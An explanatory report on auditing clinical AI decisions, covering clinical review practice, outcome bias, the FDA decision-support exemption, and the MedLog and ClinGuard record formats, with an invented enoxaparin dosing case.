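# Can a clinician audit an AI decision from its log? What records and explanations clinical review needs

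## What reviewing an AI decision means in medicine

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend drug doses, raise alarms about patients who may be getting worse and, in a few places, renew prescriptions. When an output is questioned, a licensed clinician, who is rarely a programmer, may have to judge whether it was acceptable. The main evidence is the decision log, if one exists. This is the stored record of a single output, including what went into the system, what came out and what staff did with it. Whether a clinician can reach a sound judgement from the log depends partly on the software and partly on what clinicians count as a sound judgement, which is shaped by settled habits in medicine, some of them a century old.

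### How clinicians review care

Much review concerns a single case. In a morbidity and mortality conference, a department's staff discuss deaths and complications among their own patients. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* dates the practice to the early twentieth century, when the American surgeon Ernest Codman was tracking such outcomes at his own institution. Surgical departments most often meet weekly and medical departments monthly, according to *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review of 38 articles. Clinicians at these meetings ask what the team knew at each step and why it did or did not order a test, according to Bao, Wu and colleagues in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026). Nobody has definitive evidence that the conferences improve care, partly because researchers cannot separate their effect from other influences on a hospital's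 results.

Peer review is more formal and generally concerns the care one person gave, according to SIU School of Medicine's *Patient Safety Investigation Vs. Peer Review*. Under Stanford Health Care's *Peer Review and Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE) Policy for Medical Staff* (2025), a peer is a practitioner whose competencies equal or exceed those of the person under review. Cases reach a committee through complaints, adverse events or referrals from a morbidity and mortality conference, and the committee blinds them at first to reduce bias. One member reads the medical record, requests more information if the record is insufficient, and presents the case. The doctor who gave the care may attend or respond in writing. The committee then votes, and outcomes range from no further action to a focused evaluation of the doctor's competence.

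Reviewers sometimes have only the written record to judge from, much like a clinician with an AI decision log. In *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review*, Hutchinson, Coster and Cooper (2013) had 40 physicians assess 1,566 sets of case notes from 20 English hospitals, to judge the care of people who die there. Each physician wrote a judgement on three phases of care and on the care overall, and added scores.

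Other reviews measure a series of cases against a standard. An audit might count how many patients on a blood thinner had a kidney test in the past year, when the guideline calls for one. The *Guide for Best Practice in Clinical Audit* from the Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), which runs national audits under contract to the English health service, describes clinical audit as a cycle of measuring care against agreed standards and then acting to bring practice into line. NHS England's *Clinical audits and registries* (January 2026) likewise defines it as a way to find out whether care meets standards. HQIP's *Guide for Clinical Audit Leads* (2026) also calls for audit meetings to discuss what happened to individual patients whose care missed the standard and look for root causes, and for the data to be collected again later to see whether the remedy worked.

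British guides use "clinical audit" only for reviews of a series of cases. An AI system needs reviews of single cases as well, so from here on the term means any review in which clinicians compare care with an accepted standard, whether in one case or many.

### Judging on what was known at the time

Reviewers judge a decision on what was known at the time. In the Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a well-known English case, Lord Justice Denning put the rule this way: "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." Two men had lost the use of their legs after minor operations under spinal anaesthetic at a hospital in Chesterfield. The staff had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist had inspected each ampoule, and the court cleared him of negligence because no book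 had drawn the British profession's attention to invisible cracks until 1951.

*Roe* concerned what the whole profession knew, but the same reasoning applies to the facts about one patient. A reviewer cannot use a blood result that arrived at noon to fault a dose that a doctor chose at ten.

The rule is hard to follow because people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, or the "knew-it-all-along" effect, a name that *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* credits to Fischhoff. In a related bias, called outcome bias, knowing the result affects how people judge the decision itself. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, gave 191 Dutch doctors the same written cases with different outcomes. In a case of abdominal pain, 44% of doctors told of a bad outcome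 rated the care adequate, compared with 88% of those told of a good outcome and 84% of those told no outcome. Doctors told of the bad outcome put its prior likelihood at 32%, compared with 15% among those told no outcome. The outcome made no difference in a headache case where the care had been excellent, so the bias may be worst when the quality of care is debatable, as it is in the cases reviewers are most likely to see.

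van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found the same among 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. In one of their six invented cases a trainee gives antibiotics for what looks like pneumonia and never considers a clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or gets worse because of the clot. Across the six cases identical reasoning scored 6.26 out of 10 with a good ending and 5.25 with a bad one, on a scale where 6 is the pass mark. These were written vignettes and not real committees, but the gap is large enough to turn a pass into a fail.

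Both experiments support showing reviewers a case as it stood before the outcome. Reconstructing this for a human decision takes work because staff keep adding to the chart afterwards. An AI system receives its data at a definite moment, so a hospital can store an input snapshot, an exact copy of the clinical values the system received. A reviewer can then judge the output before learning how the patient fared. A log that only points to the chart may not preserve the case as it stood, because later results and corrections may have changed what the chart shows.

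### The four audit questions

Suppose a doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, for a chest infection, and the patient is allergic to penicillin and has a severe reaction. A reviewer would want to know four things.

1. *Was the decision acceptable on what was known?* If the chart showed the allergy when the doctor signed the prescription, no competent colleague would defend it. If the chart held no allergy and the patient had denied having one, most would.
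2. *Did the decision-maker receive the right information?* The allergy may have stood in a hospital letter that nobody had entered in the chart. The doctor's judgement was then sound, and the fault lay in the practice's handling of its post.
3. *Did the decision depend on the right things?* The doctor may give amoxicillin to everyone with a cough and never open the allergy page. That habit is a fault even on days when no patient with an allergy walks in.
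4. *Does the error recur?* One such prescription in a year may be a slip at the end of a long shift. A dozen, from several doctors, suggest that the prescribing screen hides the allergy field.

The same questions apply to an AI system, though some become harder. A doctor who doubts a number can check it at the bedside, but software has only the values it receives, which may differ from what the staff knew. For example, a dosing program that receives a weight of 80 kg for a child who weighs 18 kg may calculate correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose.

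It is hard to establish whether a decision depended on the right things, even when a person made it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) notes that intensive care doctors often decide whom to admit partly on intuition, and that some writers see a double standard in asking more of a machine. The objection has some merit, since peer reviewers assess doctors' decisions without knowing how their brains produced them. But reviewers can question a doctor and can usually guess which mistakes a doctor is likely to make, whereas software can rely on patterns that no clinician would think of. The paper cites a model that predicted deaths among intensive care patients from numerous variables that nobody had selected beforehand, and in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The pattern may well have held in those data, but if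 chaplains changed their habits, the predictions would go wrong, and a reviewer who had seen only sensible outputs would have had no warning.

Recurring errors also matter more with software, because a flaw in a model can affect every patient with similar inputs at every hospital that runs it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

### What a developer or hospital can disclose

People who call for transparency in medical AI may be asking for different things. The kinds of transparency differ in who can use them and which audit questions they help answer. The last column of the table shows the questions each kind might answer in principle, though real systems often fall short.

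| What is disclosed | Who can read it | Audit question it might answer |
|---|---|---|
| The log of one decision | A clinician, if a screen sets out the values with units and times | Whether the output was acceptable; whether the system received the right information |
| An explanation of that decision | A clinician, though checking it against the model takes an engineer | Whether the output depended on the right things |
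| Documentation of the model as a whole | A clinician, for the most part | Whether the model suits patients like this one; which errors to expect again |
| Code and weights | Engineers and statisticians | Whether the output depended on the right things; whether the error recurs |

Model documentation, often called a model card, covers a model's purpose, training data, validation and limits. Abgrall and colleagues favour short "model facts" sheets for clinical users, and list what clinicians should look for: the target population, the origin of the data, the conditions in which performance drops, and whether outsiders can access the data and code. Such a sheet is the same for every patient. A reviewer might learn from it that a model performs poorly in pregnancy, but would still need the log to find out whether the system had a record of this patient's pregnancy.

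Weights are the learned numbers inside a model, and anyone who has them and the code can run it. An engineer can then replay a decision by putting the recorded inputs through the same version of the model, either unchanged or with one finding altered to see whether the output changes. A replay gives strong evidence about what the output depended on, but it requires a log of the inputs. Publishing weights mostly helps engineers. Abgrall and colleagues note that engineers typically want to see a model's inner workings in order to debug it, while clinicians care whether its outputs make clinical sense.

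### Kinds of explanation

With some models, the calculation is itself the explanation. Abgrall and colleagues call these models inherently interpretable and give decision trees and linear regression as examples. The most familiar kind on a ward is a points score such as CURB-65, which doctors use to judge how severe pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A reviewer with the five values can add up the points by hand and see exactly which ones put the patient over a threshold, but this doesn't show whether the score is a good one.

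Larger models, such as deep neural networks, do not allow this, so developers often attach a post hoc explanation, which is computed after the model produces its output. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input influenced a given result. LIME feeds the model many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple formula to the outputs. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. If the average predicted risk of sepsis is 8% and the patient's is 30%, SHAP might assign 12 of the 22 percentage points to lactate, 7 to heart rate and 3 to age. For images, a saliency map colours the regions that influenced the output most.

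These methods can expose real faults. Abgrall and colleagues describe how DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and a second, image-altering technique on models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and found that some relied on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the film. A clinician with one coloured image is in a weaker position than researchers investigating a model. The map marks an area without showing what about that area affected the output. Post hoc methods are also approximations, and may rely on features other than the ones the model used. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. It is separate from whether the explanation helps a clinician catch a wrong output.

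Language models, the software behind chatbots, can also write out reasons for a recommendation. These look like a doctor's note, so clinicians find them easy to read and may trust them too much. Bao and colleagues warn that an AI agent's written explanation may omit the findings that led to a particular decision. The model generates both the recommendation and the reasons as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons describe what caused the recommendation.

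Melissa McCradden, an AI ethicist, and Ian Stedman, a lawyer, doubt that a good clinical decision needs an explanation of the individual prediction. They argue in a review, summarised in the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, that reasonable judgements have always rested on all the evidence about a patient, and that a tool's output is one item of that evidence. This seems right for judging whether a decision was acceptable, because a reviewer can compare a recommended dose with the chart and the guideline without knowing how the software arrived at it. The argument is less helpful for the priest's visit, where the output may look fine even though its basis is unsound.

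### What "without engineering help" means

A clinician reviews without engineering help when the review takes only a patient's chart, a clinical guideline and a screen the clinician can read, with no need to query a database, read code or run statistics. This definition covers only the review itself. Engineers may have spent months building the screen, and other staff may find and prepare the case, much as a quality liaison at Stanford Health Care screens cases before the committee sees them. Rerunning the model counts as unaided if the reviewer can change a value on the screen and read the new output, but not if someone must first reinstall last year's version of the model.

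If a system's records let a clinician answer the audit questions on these terms, it might be described as having explainability sufficient for clinical audit. This is a working description, not an established legal term. Publishing the model's weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

For single cases, the condition is close to how peer reviewers already work. For a series of cases, it is stricter than normal practice, because ordinary audits of human care have specialist help. NHS England wants the analysis of these audits to combine senior clinical input with analytical and statistical skills, and expects to need a group of clinical leads more often than a single lead. A clinician reviewing logs alone might find the same mistake five times and still not know whether it was common. To find out, someone has to count all the outputs and decide which patients to include in the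 total.

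## The American legal test: can a clinician independently review the basis?

American law has a test that resembles asking whether a clinician can audit software without an engineer's help, though Congress wrote it for a different purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as medical devices much of the software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat disease, so a company may need FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some of this software by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must, among other things, let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

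While the bill was on its way to the Senate, the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson argued in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* that FDA should not regulate software if a physician has all the underlying information and can double-check the recommendation. In that case, he reasoned, the software is only supporting the physician's practice.

### The four criteria

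In the text GovInfo publishes, section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device if the software's intended purpose meets four criteria.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
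3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently.

Under the fourth criterion, the software must be intended for "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily on" any of them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient. Because the criterion concerns intended purpose, the statute does not require evidence that clinicians do this review in practice.

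FDA can also take the exemption away if it finds that software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must propose an order and allow at least 30 days for public comment before it can regulate the software as a device. In making its finding, FDA must consider, among other things, whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the software's information or recommendation.

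### What FDA recommends showing the clinician

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the criteria. This guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version dated 6 January. It is not binding, and developers may take another approach if that approach still enables independent review. For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide four kinds of information.

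The developer should state what the product is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. A kidney specialist could then see that a program meant for adults is unsuitable for a child. The FDA's examples assume users have the time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the recommendations.

The developer should list the medical information the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have. In a hypothetical example from FDA, a program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. It fails the test partly because the clinician can't tell which information from the record or the report it uses.

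**The algorithm and its validation.** FDA wants developers to explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, in enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. The explanation should cover the general approach (such as an expert panel or machine learning), the data, and the results of clinical validation studies. Clinicians need the data description to judge whether the patients resemble their own, and the results to identify groups in which performance is untested or varies a lot. In FDA's example, the developer trained the mammogram program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites but tells the clinician only that the dataset was large and included supplemental imaging and biopsies. FDA considers this inadequate because the developer doesn't disclose whether the development and validation data were independent, or the mix of sites, breast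 density and ethnicity.

The output should include relevant information about the individual patient and any "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. FDA adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient will help clinicians understand a recommendation. Its example of good practice is a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The program names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The mammogram program, by contrast, gives the clinician no way to understand which key variables influenced its recommendations.

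A clinician reading the kidney program's output could immediately answer the first two audit questions: whether the recommendation was acceptable given what was known, and whether the system received the right information. The description of the algorithm is a form of model documentation. FDA also warns against information overload and advises putting the details that matter most for the decision first. It adds that some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether their design works.

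### Urgent decisions and automation bias

FDA does not consider the fourth criterion met if the software is for a critical, time-sensitive decision, however well the developer explains it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device.

FDA's underlying concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. A clinician may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no prompt appeared (an error of omission). FDA says the bias increases in urgent situations, where people have too little time to consider other information. FDA also considers how automated the software is.

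The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes FDA for supporting the point with a single 2004 paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, although physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. Experiments with clinicians provide more direct evidence on automation bias than an aerospace paper. Thompson objects on legal grounds. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, he complained that FDA had added the time-critical test to the 2022 guidance without any basis in the statute. He is right that the four criteria do not mention time. But Congress did tell FDA to consider whether clinicians have a "reasonable opportunity" to review when it withdraws an exemption, so time plausibly matters to independent review as well.

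### What changed from 2022

The 2022 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, was stricter about software that gives a single answer. FDA held that software giving a specific diagnosis, a treatment plan or a risk score directs the clinician instead of offering a recommendation, and so fails the third criterion. In January 2025, FDA rejected a petition against the 2022 guidance, and a year later it loosened some of the same positions, according to an article in the National Law Review.

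FDA still says that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means not enforcing the device requirements. The law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has changed its enforcement but not its interpretation of the statute. Such software may still legally be a device, and FDA could change its policy without action by Congress. Another National Law Review article notes that FDA does not say how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one.

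FDA's treatment of urgent decisions changed less than it seems. The 2022 guidance counted time-critical use against software under both the third and fourth criteria, and FDA has now removed it from the third but kept it under the fourth. Covington describes the restriction under the fourth criterion as an addition, but the 2022 text that Innolitics reproduces already contained it in almost the same words. The 6 January version of the new guidance still had a stray reference to time-critical decisions under the third criterion, and FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete it.

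A smaller edit matters more for audit. In 2022 FDA recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations, but it now recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods. A developer might read this as permission to say little more than "a machine-learning model trained on hospital records". However, FDA also added to the same passage that the summary must be sufficient for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation.

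### A heart-risk calculator and two variants

FDA's examples of software with a single appropriate output include a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, current and past smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides by two FDA staff members, confirm that the program meets every criterion except the third and that FDA would exercise enforcement discretion. The BNP result comes from a laboratory device, but a single, clinically meaningful test result counts as medical information. A stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor would count as a pattern, so software that used it would fail the first criterion.

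A clinician could easily review this calculator. The labelling would describe which patients it suits, how to measure the inputs and how accurate the predictions were in validation. The output would show the patient's values and flag any that were missing. Suppose it gave a high risk for a slim patient with normal blood pressure and a normal BNP, and the inputs showed a long smoking history. A doctor who knew that the patient had never smoked would see the mistake without knowing the formula.

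In the first excluded version, the software also uses data on genetic variants whose relevance to the recommendation is not established. According to Faruq and Deoras, this fails the first and second criteria. FDA treats genetic sequences and sets of variants as patterns, and it expects accepted sources to support the relevance of medical information. The genetic data would also make independent review harder, although that is not the formal reason for the exclusion. If a variant doubles the predicted risk and the literature gives no reason for the increase, a clinician has nothing to compare the result with.

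The other variant has the same functionality as the original but predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras list it as failing the fourth criterion. The only stated difference is how soon the event might happen, and the inputs may be just as familiar and the labelling just as clear. This distinction is reasonable for a doctor who has to act on the output within minutes, but it makes little sense for an auditor, who could examine either calculation a week later and take as long as the case needs.

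Covington notes that FDA does not define "time-critical". In its examples, FDA tolerates software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but excludes the 24-hour prediction. It also counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without giving a time frame. These examples give little guidance to a developer whose model predicts events over the next week or two.

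### Where the test stops

Neither the statute nor the guidance requires a developer to disclose source code or weights to the clinician. FDA recommends plain-language background on the underlying sources even when the software is complex or proprietary. On this view, a company can keep its model secret and still let a clinician independently review a decision, if it discloses the inputs, the evidence and how the software handled the patient in question.

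Congress had in mind a clinician at the point of care who reviews a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. An auditor reviews the decision later and needs the same information to have been kept. Section 520(o) does not require anyone to keep it, and FDA does not ask for logs or retained records in its guidance on the exemption. For example, the kidney program might recommend a treatment while noting that the latest potassium result is missing, and the result might arrive an hour later. If the program stored nothing, the chart would then contain a potassium value that the software never had, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the software ignored it. The program could still have satisfied the fourth criterion, because it showed the doctor that the result was missing. A hospital may keep such records for other reasons, and separate federal rules cover model documentation,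 but the exemption does not depend on either.

For the same reason the test is little help with recurring errors, since nobody can count them without a record of past outputs.

Software that fails the test is a device, subject to FDA's oversight. It can still be legal, and clinicians may still be able to audit it. Software that passes falls outside the device rules, so FDA does not review it before sale and much of the burden of catching errors falls on the clinician. Most of the software that hospitals might be keenest to audit is in the device category, such as sepsis alarms, programs that read scans and alerts about patients who are getting worse. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

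### Clear rules and complex models

The test is arguably workable for software that follows published rules. According to a National Law Review commentary for companies, software is probably exempt if it relies on ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. FDA's examples are also specific enough to copy. The agency accepts a program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, because the clinician gets the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength and a note of which studies best match the patient. A similar program for depression fails because it supplies neither the full reports nor the note on matching studies. Its developer would know what to add, and a psychiatrist could then read the studies and disagree with the ranking.

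The "basis" is less clear for complex models. When software applies a guideline, the basis is the guideline and the facts about the patient, and a clinician can work through both. A neural network with hundreds of inputs has no such rule to look up. Its basis might be the training data, the validation results or a list of the inputs that influenced this output, and each allows a different check. Validation results might show that a model is right nine times in ten, but not whether it is right about this patient. A list of influential inputs comes closer to answering the third audit question, whether the output depended on the right things. FDA faults the mammogram program for lacking such information but sets no standard for whether such a list is faithful to the model, so a developer could attach a post hoc explanation that looks sensible but is wrong.

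Covington complains that FDA announced the guidance as being about AI but did not directly address how AI-enabled products could meet the criteria. It says the guidance does not discuss proprietary algorithms based on something other than well-accepted sources, or newer products such as medical chatbots for clinicians. The guidance mentions machine learning only as one of several approaches that a developer might summarise.

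Language models make the problem worse. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper notes that many of these products run on another company's model, with limited transparency into its training data or architecture. Their developers would struggle to describe the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether it represents the clinician's patients. The FDA paper concerns regulated devices, not exempt software, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that it sets no policy. But a developer seeking the exemption for a tool built on the same kind of model would have the same limited knowledge of that model.

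Some clinicians' organisations do not want to evaluate such products. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

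## MedLog: what a record of one AI decision contains

A clinician who audits software after the event needs a stored record, but the American exemption does not require anyone to keep one. Hospitals log who opened which patient's chart and when, but these logs do not capture the use of AI models. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) proposed MedLog, a standard format for recording that use. They posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it in June 2026 to report four pilots: intensive care alerts in Bern, tetanus monitoring in Ho Chi Minh City, sepsis reporting in San Diego and appointment scheduling in New York.

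The idea for MedLog comes from syslog, a protocol that lets computers of all kinds send event records to a central server. MedLog creates one record each time something calls an AI model, whether the caller is a doctor, a scheduled job or another model.

### The nine fields

Noori and colleagues define the contents of each field but do not link the fields to the four audit questions. The third column below and most of the fourth are therefore matters of judgement.

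| Field | What it holds | Audit question it serves | Can a clinician read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | An identifier for the record, the server, the MedLog version, and the times at which the system retrieved the inputs and called the model | Whether the system received the right information | The times, yes; the rest is for engineers |
| Model instance | The model and its version, with references to its model card and data sheet | Whether the error recurs with this version | Yes, if the references lead to plain-language documents |
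| User identity | The process that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it | Whether the error recurs in one clinic or workflow | Yes, if the screen shows names instead of codes |
| Target identity | The patient, or the insurance claim, that the output concerns | Whether the system received the right patient's information | Yes |
| Inputs | Clinical values or prompts; for large files such as scans, an identifier for retrieving them | Whether the output was acceptable; whether the system received the right information | Yes for labelled values with units; with difficulty for long prompts |
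| Internal artifacts | Reasoning traces, retrieved documents, confidence estimates, rankings of the inputs, saliency maps | Whether the output depended on the right things | Mostly not; the field is for technical staff |
| Outputs | Scores, text, recommendations and explanations meant for patients or clinicians | Whether the output was acceptable | Yes |
| Outcomes | What staff did next and what happened to the patient, where someone can link these to the output | Whether the error recurs and does harm | Yes |
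| User feedback | Ratings and comments | Whether the error recurs | Yes |

A MedLog record gives the weakest support for answering the third audit question, whether the output depended on the right things. Most of the evidence is in the internal artifacts, which are optional and which the paper assigns to researchers and to the engineers who run models in production. A clinician would instead read the explanation in the outputs field, which the system may have condensed from those artifacts. An engineer could compare the two and find that the explanation left something out, but that wouldn't establish that the longer version accurately described how the model produced its output.

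The version number in the model field is not always enough to replay a decision. Some models keep learning or store memories between uses, so two outputs with the same version number can come from different states of the model. For these models, Noori and colleagues suggest saving a copy of the model's state or memory in the internal artifacts field, which is optional. A hospital that leaves this field out would be unable to replay the decision.

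### How messages build a record

The system writes each record in stages. When the model starts, a first message stores the header, model, user, target and inputs under a new event identifier. Later messages use that identifier to add the artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback as they become available. The record therefore still contains the inputs if the model crashes, and someone can add an outcome that occurs later, such as a bleed the following week.

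This design could also help reduce hindsight bias. Because the outcome arrives in a separate message, a review screen could hide it until the reviewer has judged the output, though the protocol doesn't specify this.

The *MedLog API Specification* is an early technical version from the Zitnik Lab, which is led by one of the paper's senior authors. It gives each message its own timestamp, and a message cannot be changed once written. A correction would therefore have to be added as a new message alongside the original.

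Some systems take several steps to reach an output. For example, a system might search the notes for the reason a patient needs a blood thinner, look up the guideline, and then calculate a dose. Each step gets its own record. A shared run identifier groups the steps, and a parent identifier shows which earlier step each one builds on. A reviewer who finds a wrong dose can trace it back through these records and might discover that the system misread the notes in the first step.

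However, the Zitnik Lab specification requires neither of these identifiers, so a developer could apparently send valid messages that nobody can later join together. Noori and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to define a single use of a model when an AI agent consults tools and other models, and they leave a fuller demonstration on such systems to future work.

### A constructed example: a dose of enoxaparin

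In this invented case, a man of 70 who weighs 70 kg has a clot in a leg vein. At 09:15 an AI dosing program recommends enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, at 70 mg every 12 hours. The program used a creatinine level of 1.1 mg/dL from the previous morning. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, so a high level suggests that they are working poorly. A nurse had drawn a new sample at 08:30, but the laboratory doesn't file the result of 2.3 mg/dL until 09:40.

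The kidneys clear enoxaparin, so the dose depends on how well they work. Doctors commonly estimate this with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which for a man is:

Creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight (kg) ÷ (72 × creatinine (mg/dL))

With the older result, the clearance is 70 × 70 ÷ (72 × 1.1), or about 62 mL/min. With the newer one it is 70 × 70 ÷ (72 × 2.3), or 29.6.

The American label for enoxaparin gives 1 mg/kg every 12 hours as a standard dose for treating such a clot, and 1 mg/kg once a day when clearance is below 30. The recommendation matches the label at a clearance of 62, but at 29.6 it is twice the labelled daily dose, which raises the risk of bleeding.

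A log that stored only the rounded clearance would show 30, which is not below the cut-off. If the man weighed 71 kg instead of 70, the unrounded figure would also reach 30. The record therefore needs the original values, including the weight and when it was measured. The formula also assumes a stable creatinine, but his has doubled in a day. His true clearance may therefore be below 29.6, and a careful doctor would worry about the new result even if it were above 30.

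### Why one value needs three times

Suppose the patient bleeds, and a week later a pharmacist reviews the recommendation. The program made it at 09:15, 25 minutes before a creatinine result of 2.3 reached the chart. But the sample was collected at 08:30, and many charts list laboratory results by collection time. The pharmacist would see the result listed at 08:30 and might reasonably conclude that the program ignored a result 45 minutes old.

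To avoid this mistake, the log needs to record when staff drew the sample, when the laboratory filed the result, and when the program retrieved it. The drawing time shows how old the value was, and the filing time shows whether the program could have had it.

If the laboratory had instead filed the 2.3 at 09:05 and the program had still used 1.1 at 09:15, the pharmacist should reach a different conclusion and suspect the data feed, which may refresh only every hour. The calculation and the dose would be the same in both cases.

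The times also help the reviewer judge what the staff did. A doctor who signed the order at 09:20 acted on the best information available. If a nurse gave the first injection at 10:00, the new result had been in the chart for 20 minutes, and the reviewer should ask whether a person or program was supposed to check again before the injection. The patient's care can be unacceptable even if the recommendation was acceptable given what was known at the time.

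MedLog's header records when the data were retrieved and when the model was called. Noori and colleagues do not list when a sample was drawn or its result filed among the header's contents, so a hospital would have to attach these times to each value in the inputs field. That field is empty in the sample message in the Zitnik Lab specification, which suggests that developers decide how much detail to include.

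### Snapshots and pointers

A log can hold the creatinine value itself or a pointer to its place in the chart. Noori and colleagues allow pointers for inputs too large to copy, such as scans and genomes, and recommend them more widely to limit the spread of patient data. The Bern pilot stored pointers to cells in the hospital's research database.

How misleading a pointer can be depends on what it refers to. A pointer that searches for "the latest creatinine" returns 1.1 at 09:15 but 2.3 after 09:40. A pointer to the specific laboratory entry returns 1.1 unless the laboratory corrects that entry. A pointer to a fixed version of the entry still returns 1.1 after a correction, provided the hospital keeps old versions. For raw media such as images, Noori and colleagues recommend references computed from the content, so that an altered file no longer matches its reference.

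An input snapshot avoids these problems for the few numbers that a dosing program uses. It should copy the values as the model received them, because errors can arise between the chart and the model. For example, many laboratories outside the United States report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 1.1 mg/dL is about 97 µmol/L. If a program failed to convert the units, a copy of the chart would show a normal 97 µmol/L while the model calculated with 97 mg/dL. Noori and colleagues suggest collecting records at the gateway that passes requests to the model, which is a good place to catch this kind of error.

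Missing values need as much care as recorded ones. A blank creatinine field may mean that nobody ordered the test, the laboratory had not finished it, or the feed dropped the result. Some programs fill gaps with an earlier value or an average, which a reviewer could mistake for a real measurement. In the tetanus pilot, Noori and colleagues wanted to re-examine 24 false alarms from one patient, but only 20 had usable waveforms in the log.

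Some records may have no inputs. Noori and colleagues describe a minimal version of MedLog, for places with limited infrastructure, that contains only the header, model and outputs. A hospital could use these records to count how often a program recommended enoxaparin, but a pharmacist could not use them to judge whether 70 mg twice a day was right for this man.

### ClinGuard's decision record

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, October 2026) shows what a richer record can offer and how a pointer can undo that benefit. It describes software that sits between an AI agent and a hospital's systems. The agent proposes administrative steps, such as referring a patient to a nursing facility. A separate checker applies the hospital's written rules, then approves the step, sends it back for revision, or blocks it and calls in a person. The software writes a decision record for each proposal.

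The paper includes a sample record in which the agent proposes sending a referral without a required screening form. The record identifies the rule that the proposal failed and the rule's version, gives the missing form as the reason, and includes an instruction for staff to obtain it. It also lists two facilities that the system considered, with the reason for rejecting each, and shows that a case manager has yet to sign off. A nurse or doctor could follow most of this with modest help from an on-screen display. MedLog can hold such details but does not require them.

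The reasons for the checker's verdict are also more trustworthy than a language model's explanation of its own output, because the failed rule is what produced the verdict. But they don't explain why the agent proposed an incomplete referral.

The sample record's weakness is its clinical data. The part labelled as a snapshot holds no clinical values, only a timestamp, four pointers to the chart and a hash (a short code computed from the data). One of the pointers is a search for the patient's most recent creatinine. In the enoxaparin case, a reviewer who followed that pointer would get 2.3 and be misled in the way described above.

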